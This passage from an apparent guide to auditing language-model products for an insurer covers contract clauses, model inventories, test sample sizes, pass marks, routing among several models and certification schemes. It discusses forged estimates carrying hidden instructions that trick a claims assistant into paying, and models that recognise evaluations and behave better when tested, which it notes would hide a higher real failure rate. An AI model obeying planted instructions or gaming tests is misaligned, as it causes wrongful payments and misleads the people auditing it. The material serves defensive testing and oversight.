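A pass could also be misleading. Two wrongful payments in 1,000 is a rate of only 0.2%, but if one came from a trick that works every time, a fraudster who discovered it could use it on every claim. The insurer should investigate each wrongful payment even when the assistant passes. Human approval also works only if the insurer has enough staff to read the estimates carefully, which it may not have after months of automatic payments.

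**Notice of faults**

> The Supplier shall notify the Customer within 72 hours of learning of a fault in the Service, or in any model it uses, that could reasonably cause a wrongful payment, physical injury or disclosure of Customer data. The notice shall name the affected functions and recommend precautions, but need not describe how to exploit the fault. The Customer may suspend those functions immediately without charge, and may terminate without a fee if the fault remains after 30 days.

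The 72 hours start when the software company learns of the fault, so the deadline never starts if OpenAI doesn't tell it. If the company learns of the fault under a confidentiality agreement, it may have to break one contract to comply with the other. Before signing such an agreement, it should seek permission to warn customers.

The wording "could reasonably cause" is also open to dispute. A cautious software company might report every small error until the insurer stopped reading the notices, while a less careful one could decide that a fault was too unlikely to report. Agreed examples would reduce both problems. The right to suspend is useful only if staff can take over the affected work. Terminating the contract may not remove the fault if the insurer's next vendor uses the same model.

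## Auditing a portfolio of models

The insurer's contract with the software company covers only one product. Its staff probably use others that depend on language models, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or a fraud detection service. An audit of the whole portfolio has seven steps:

1. List every model in use and its sales route, including models hidden inside products.
2. Rank the uses by how much harm a failure could cause.
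3. Run the same tests on every model that could do a given job, with the filters, prompts and settings it has in live use.
4. Compare the results with pass marks chosen beforehand.
5. Restrict or remove models that fail.
6. Test again after each change.
7. Keep logs that show which model answered each request.

The insurer needs its vendors' cooperation for the testing and the logs, so it should negotiate audit rights before it buys. It also needs an auditor with some independence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), from an industry body that publishes security standards, tells auditors to confirm that a customer doesn't rely solely on its providers' audits, and that the people who run an AI system don't control its assessment. The insurer's claims department shouldn't assess the assistant, because the department saves money by using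 it.

### Finding the models

The insurer has to ask its software vendors which models they use. It should also check its own network records for AI tools that staff have adopted without approval, which the Cloud Security Alliance calls "shadow AI". The alliance's guidelines extend this search to internal bots, plug-ins and automations that employees have built without writing code.

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the components in an AI system, modelled on the lists that software companies keep for security. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommended about 50 fields for it, including each model's producer, version, licence and known limitations, and how data flows between components and outside services. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two most common formats for software lists, can both record models and datasets.

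*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a shorter starting list that separates a model's origin (the organisation that created it) from its supplier (the organisation or service that provided it). The insurer's list would then have one entry for Claude supplied through Amazon Bedrock and another for Claude supplied by Microsoft inside Copilot. If Anthropic announced a fault, the insurer could find both entries.

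These lists have gaps that matter for safety. A company without access to a model's files can't calculate their hash, a digital fingerprint that identifies the exact version. Under the G7 guidance, it should enter "unknown", as the software company would have to do for Claude. The G7 group also considered a field for how much a system may decide by itself but left it out, so a complete bill of materials might not mention that the assistant can pay claims without approval. The insurer should add that field to its own list.

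Friedman and Leiserson describe adoption of bills of materials as "nascent", with no agreement on the minimum one must contain. They also note that many large developers treat their training data as a trade secret, and suggest recording such gaps. As an interim step, they would require vendors to know what is in their products and answer questions about it, without handing over a formal list. A small insurer could get this promise more easily than a full bill of materials, but would have to trust the vendor's answers.

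### Ranking uses by possible harm

The insurer should rank uses instead of models, because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

| Use | Worst plausible failure | Can outsiders send it text? | Does a person check the result? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying small claims | Pays forged estimates again and again | Yes | No | High |
| Answering policyholders' questions | Gives advice that leads to an injury | Yes | No | High |
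| Sorting incoming mail | Delays an urgent claim | Yes | Yes, but later | Medium |
| Summarising internal meetings in Copilot | Misreports a decision | Rarely | Usually | Low |

A use deserves more testing if outsiders can send it text, because they can attack it deliberately. It also deserves more if nobody checks the result before it takes effect. The ranking can change even when the models stay the same. If the insurer raised the limit for automatic payments from €500 to €5,000, each forged estimate could cost ten times as much.

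### Testing the models as deployed

GSA, the federal purchasing agency behind the US contract clause, has tested a portfolio of this kind. It had access to models through Azure, Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, according to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described testing a model with no system prompt, then with an ordinary one, then with a "negative" one, and taking the results to a safety board.

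Testing without a system prompt helps to separate the model's own behaviour from the effect of the prompt. But the insurer's main test should use the product exactly as policyholders will use it.

GSA approves "families" of models, and Whitman planned to present Grok 3 and Grok 4 together. Approving a family saves work, but an insurer should approve exact versions because a new release may be easier to attack than the one before it.

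GSA's results for Grok show why an audit record should include the settings used in testing. GSA's safety team found that Grok 4 met its guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. Yet in early 2026, largely because of safety concerns, Grok was still missing from USAi, the platform where federal staff can try several developers' models. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) quotes a GSA report that found a "broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Both findings may be right, because they could concern different versions or settings. A buyer who knew only that Grok had passed or failed couldn't tell which finding applied to its own product.

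The test set should come mainly from the insurer's own work. In August 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft four-stage method for building such tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with "one-size-fits-all tests". For the claims assistant, the set could include genuine old estimates, the same estimates with hidden instructions added, and questions about dangers such as flooded rooms. The genuine estimates are important because they would expose an assistant that avoids paying forged claims only by rejecting every claim.

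The insurer should report each kind of failure separately. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) gave 20 commercial models the same 250 prompts, 25 for each of ten safety policies, and had an automated grader mark the answers. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. Averaged across models, the score was 95.7% for misinformation but only 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. A single overall grade would have hidden that difference, which is a good reason to be wary of averages even though Contreras's company sells the testing tool and the models are now old.

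The insurer should also keep writing new attacks. In *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of more than 300 references, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that defences built for fixed attacks often do worse against unfamiliar or adaptive ones.

### How many tests are enough

A model that passes every test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

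```
upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that answered all 25 of Contreras's prompts on one policy safely could therefore still fail on about one similar prompt in nine.

Comparing two models takes more tests than checking one. Suppose the insurer wants to tell a model that fails 2% of the time from one that fails 4%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting the real one. The standard formula uses 1.96 for the first requirement and 0.84 for the second:

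```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
  = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004
  ≈ 1,140 tests per model
```

With 300 tests per model, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 30%. Many small comparisons of safety scores are therefore likely to miss differences that matter to a buyer.

The insurer needs fewer prompts if it gives both models the same ones and compares the results prompt by prompt. In the extreme case, where the worse model fails on every prompt that the better model fails on, about 390 prompts are enough. If the models' failures are unrelated, using the same prompts for both doesn't reduce the number needed.

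All these figures assume independent tests, and real test sets often break that assumption. A tester might write 30 tricks and reword each one ten times to get 300 prompts. If a model resists one version of a trick, it will probably resist most of the others, so the extra versions add less information. A common correction, where *m* is the number of versions per trick and ρ measures how alike their results are, is

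```
effective tests = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]
```

If the 300 prompts come in groups of ten versions, and results within a group have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, they give about as much information as 55 independent prompts. If the model passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is then about 5% instead of 1%.

Developers and vendors make similar mistakes. NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can rely on unstated assumptions and misjudge uncertainty. The publication it announces, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), recommends statistical models that also estimate each question's difficulty. An insurer without a statistician can get part of the benefit by writing more distinct tricks and fewer variations of each.

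Calling the models costs little compared with the staff time needed to write prompts and judge answers. According to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), GSA hopes to spare federal agencies some of that work by handling acquisition and testing for them on USAi, which is becoming a paid service. Insurers could similarly share a test set through a trade association, but each would still have to run it on its own products.

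### Setting pass marks

A pass mark can reject good products as well as bad ones. Suppose the insurer wants to reject an assistant that wrongly pays 1% of altered estimates and keep one that pays 0.2% of them.

| Rule | Chance that the 1% assistant passes | Chance that the 0.2% assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tests, no failures allowed | 5% | 55% |
| 1,000 tests, up to two failures allowed | 0.3% | 68% |
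| 1,000 tests, up to four failures allowed | 3% | 95% |

The draft contract clause on test thresholds used the two-failure rule, which almost never passes the bad assistant but would reject the good one about a third of the time. Allowing four failures seems a better compromise here, unless a single wrongful payment would be very costly.

The insurer should choose the rule before anyone sees the results, and decide who may grant exceptions. Otherwise a department that has already promised its managers the new assistant will be tempted to explain away the failures. A pass mark also depends on how much risk the buyer will accept. While GSA was keeping Grok off USAi, the Pentagon said it looked forward to deploying Grok on its own platform. The Pentagon's responsible AI team had circulated memos about Grok's safety problems too.

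### A portfolio with one weak model

Suppose a later version of the assistant uses a router to divide policyholders' questions among three models, and the insurer's tests produce these results:

| Model | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 requests | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.5% | 350 | 35% |
| B | 25% | 1% | 250 | 25% |
| C | 5% | 8% | 400 | 40% |
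| All three | 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 100% |

The average failure rate is 1%, which might be low enough for the whole product to pass. But Model C handles only 5% of the traffic and causes 40% of the failures, so a user who can route every request to it faces a failure rate of 8%.

A random sample of traffic would be a poor way to discover this, because only about 57 of 1,140 sampled requests would go to Model C. If five of those failed, C's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 19%. The insurer should test each model equally often and use the traffic shares only to calculate the average.

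Removing C wouldn't prevent all 400 of its failures, because another model would have to answer its questions. If Model A answered them and failed at its usual rate, the total would fall from 1,000 to 625. The reduction would be smaller if the router had been sending C unusually difficult questions.

Whether the average matters depends on how failures happen. For accidental mistakes it is a reasonable measure, and the insurer can work out how much traffic a weak model may take. If *T* is the pass mark, *f* is the weak model's failure rate and *r* is the average rate of the other models, the weak model's share *w* must satisfy

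```
w ≤ (T − r) / (f − r)
```

Here *r* is about 0.63%, so with a pass mark of 1%, C's share can be at most 5%, which is its current share. If the pass mark were 0.7%, C's share would have to be less than 1%.

For deliberate attacks the average is irrelevant, because an attacker can keep trying until a request reaches the weakest model. Every model within the attacker's reach has to meet the pass mark by itself. This suggests a rule for access and routing:

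```
allowed models for a use = models that each meet the pass mark for that use
route = the cheapest available allowed model, or a person if there is none
```

The router excludes the models that failed before it compares prices, and fallback lists exclude them too. The insurer can make an exception and rely on the average if failures are accidental and easy to correct and users can't influence which model handles a request. Model C might therefore summarise internal notes that staff will read anyway, but it couldn't approve payments or tell a policyholder whether a flooded room is safe.

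A cautious insurer would compare the upper bound, rather than the measured rate, with the pass mark. Model A's 0.5% would be about six failures in 1,140 tests, which gives an upper bound of about 1%. Even the best of the three models would then be borderline, and the insurer would need more tests to be confident in it.

Failures also differ in cost. Suppose Model C only sorted mail and each mistake cost €20 to correct, while Model B approved payments and each mistake cost €500. C's 400 failures would cost €8,000 and B's 250 would cost €125,000, so the insurer should work on Model B first, even though C's failure rate is eight times as high.

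### Retests and logs

The insurer should repeat the tests when a model version, filter, system prompt, routing rule or supplier changes. It should also test occasionally when nothing seems to have changed, in case a provider has altered or replaced a model without notice. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, auditors should check that customers have a process for reviewing vendors' changes, such as new model versions, and a way to go back to the previous arrangement.

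Frequent tests produce false alarms. An assistant with a 95% chance of passing each test has a nearly even chance of failing at least once in 12 monthly tests. One failure should therefore lead to temporary restrictions and a second test, not immediate removal. But the number of retakes needs a limit, because the assistant that wrongly pays 1% of altered estimates has only a 3% chance of passing any one test but a 44% chance of passing at least once in 20.

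For each request, the log should record:

- the use, and the time of the request
- the model, its exact version and the company that hosted it
- the versions of the filter, system prompt and routing rule
- whether a fallback model answered, or the first model refused
- what the assistant did, and whether a person approved it

A product's failure rate can rise even when no model has changed. If the router began sending 15% of questions to Model C and 60% to Model A, the average failure rate would rise from 1% to 1.75%. Tests of the individual models would give the same results as before, and an auditor could find the cause only from the traffic shares in the logs.

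### Ready-made benchmarks, lists and certificates

An insurer doesn't have to build all of this from scratch, but the available tools examine different things.

| Tool | What it examines | What the insurer could learn | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | A model, or a chat system with its safeguards | How often it gives harmful answers, compared with a reference | No conversations longer than one exchange |
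| AI bill of materials | A system's components | Which models a product contains and where they came from | No measurement of behaviour |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management process | Whether the company has a system for managing AI risks | No pass mark for a particular model |
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI controls | Mostly a company's processes | Whether the right checks exist and staff carry them out | Leaves the choice of tests to the company |
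| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | How the agent responded to attacks | The vendor decides which agent it covers |

AILuminate, the safety benchmark from MLCommons, covers 12 hazard categories with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Keeping the official prompts private makes it harder for developers to train on them. A model earns the top grade, "Excellent", if it gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts, and the test has enough prompts to measure a rate that low.

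The other grades are relative. A "Good" model gives between half and one and a half times as many harmful answers as a reference system, so a buyer can't tell from the grade how often the model fails. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk. Developers can also keep models out of the published results, and the models MLCommons lists as missing include one each from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA. A missing grade is therefore a reason to ask the developer why, but it isn't evidence that the model did badly.

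ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that gives organisations a structured framework for governing AI systems (Tamura, *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*). ISO/IEC 42006 sets competence and consistency rules for the bodies that certify organisations against it (ISO, 2025). A certified software company should have someone responsible for finding weaknesses, such as an assistant that obeys hidden instructions, but its own assistant could still have that weakness.

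The Cloud Security Alliance's controls are more detailed and include technical work. For example, auditors check whether a customer regularly attacks its own AI applications and uses the findings to improve them. The alliance also publishes separate guidelines for product vendors, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, which cover components from other companies in those vendors' products. The insurer could audit itself with the customer version and ask the software company for its results from the vendor version.

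The AIUC-1 standard comes closest to testing the finished assistant. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls. An accredited auditor reviews the evidence, while AIUC tests the agent with simulated attacks and repeats its technical tests every quarter. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, says the process examines production code and logs and uses thousands of adversarial prompts. Since June 2026, certified companies have been able to display the AIUC-1 mark in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

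The security specialist Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. The vendor chooses and pays the auditor, as companies paid the agencies that rated them before the 2008 financial crisis. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says its assessments are free of conflicts of interest because it doesn't also act as a consultant. That removes one conflict, but Schellman still depends on vendors for business. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified unsafe agents. That gives them a real incentive to certify only safe ones once they have sold enough insurance.

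Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. If the software company replaced the OpenAI model after the audit, the certificate would describe an earlier version of the product.

There appears to be no published evidence that any of these five tools reduces harm. The arguments for them are about what they examine, and none includes a comparison of incidents before and after adoption, or between companies that use the tool and similar ones that don't. Such a comparison would be difficult because careful companies are more likely to seek certificates and would probably have fewer incidents anyway. Public incident counts don't help much. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts recorded incidents at 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but AI use also grew. Insurance claims at AIUC could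 eventually provide better evidence, if AIUC publishes them and also insures uncertified agents.

For the claims assistant, a bill of materials and a recent AIUC-1 report would be the most useful documents to request. The insurer would still need to test the assistant with its own doctored estimates, because no other test checks for the failure that would cost the insurer money.

### What a customer can't audit from outside

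| Question | Why the insurer can't answer it | Who could |
|---|---|---|
| What data and methods did the developer use in training? | Developers keep much of this secret | The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents; outside reviewers the developer admits |
| What did the developer's internal tests find? | The developer chooses what to publish | The AI Office; outside reviewers with the full results |
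| Could the model help someone build a weapon? | The tests need specialists and secure handling | Government testing bodies; specialists the developer hires |
| Does the model behave differently when it detects a test? | The insurer sees only the answers | The developer; researchers with access to the model's internal workings |

Rare failures are also impractical to measure because of the sample size required. To show that a model gives a certain kind of dangerous answer less than once in 100,000 requests, a tester would need about 300,000 independent requests without a failure. Specialists can search more efficiently by concentrating on the attacks most likely to work, but their results don't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use.

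In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, works with other agencies to assess models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). Its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (NIST) is useful to buyers because DeepSeek publishes little about safety. CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA) develop ways to test models before and after deployment (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026).

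Other public bodies can run tests that a business shouldn't attempt. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack (FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026)). This is consistent with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak in Claude or GPT, because a model can resist universal jailbreaks and still give some dangerous answers.

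Models that recognise tests are a harder problem, because more testing doesn't solve it. Contreras lists models that change their behaviour when they sense an evaluation among the newer difficulties for testers. Suppose a model recognises a share *s* of the tests, fails at rate *a* when it does, and fails at rate *b* when it doesn't. The measured failure rate is

```
measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b
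```

If the model recognises 80% of the tests and never fails those, but otherwise fails 5% of the time, the insurer will measure a failure rate of 1%. Running ten times as many tests would only make the insurer more confident in the wrong number. Secret test questions, such as those in a NIST programme described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, stop developers from training on the answers, but a model might still recognise an unfamiliar question as a test.

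The insurer can make the model less likely to recognise a test by altering real estimates and submitting them through the same channel as genuine claims. It can also have staff recheck a random sample of real payments each month. If the assistant wrongly pays 1% of altered estimates in tests but staff find that it paid 5% of the forged ones among real claims, the cause could be a new kind of forgery that the tests didn't cover or a model that recognised the tests. The developer has a better chance of finding out which, because it can examine the model's internal activity and hidden reasoning, but it would need the insurer's examples to do so.
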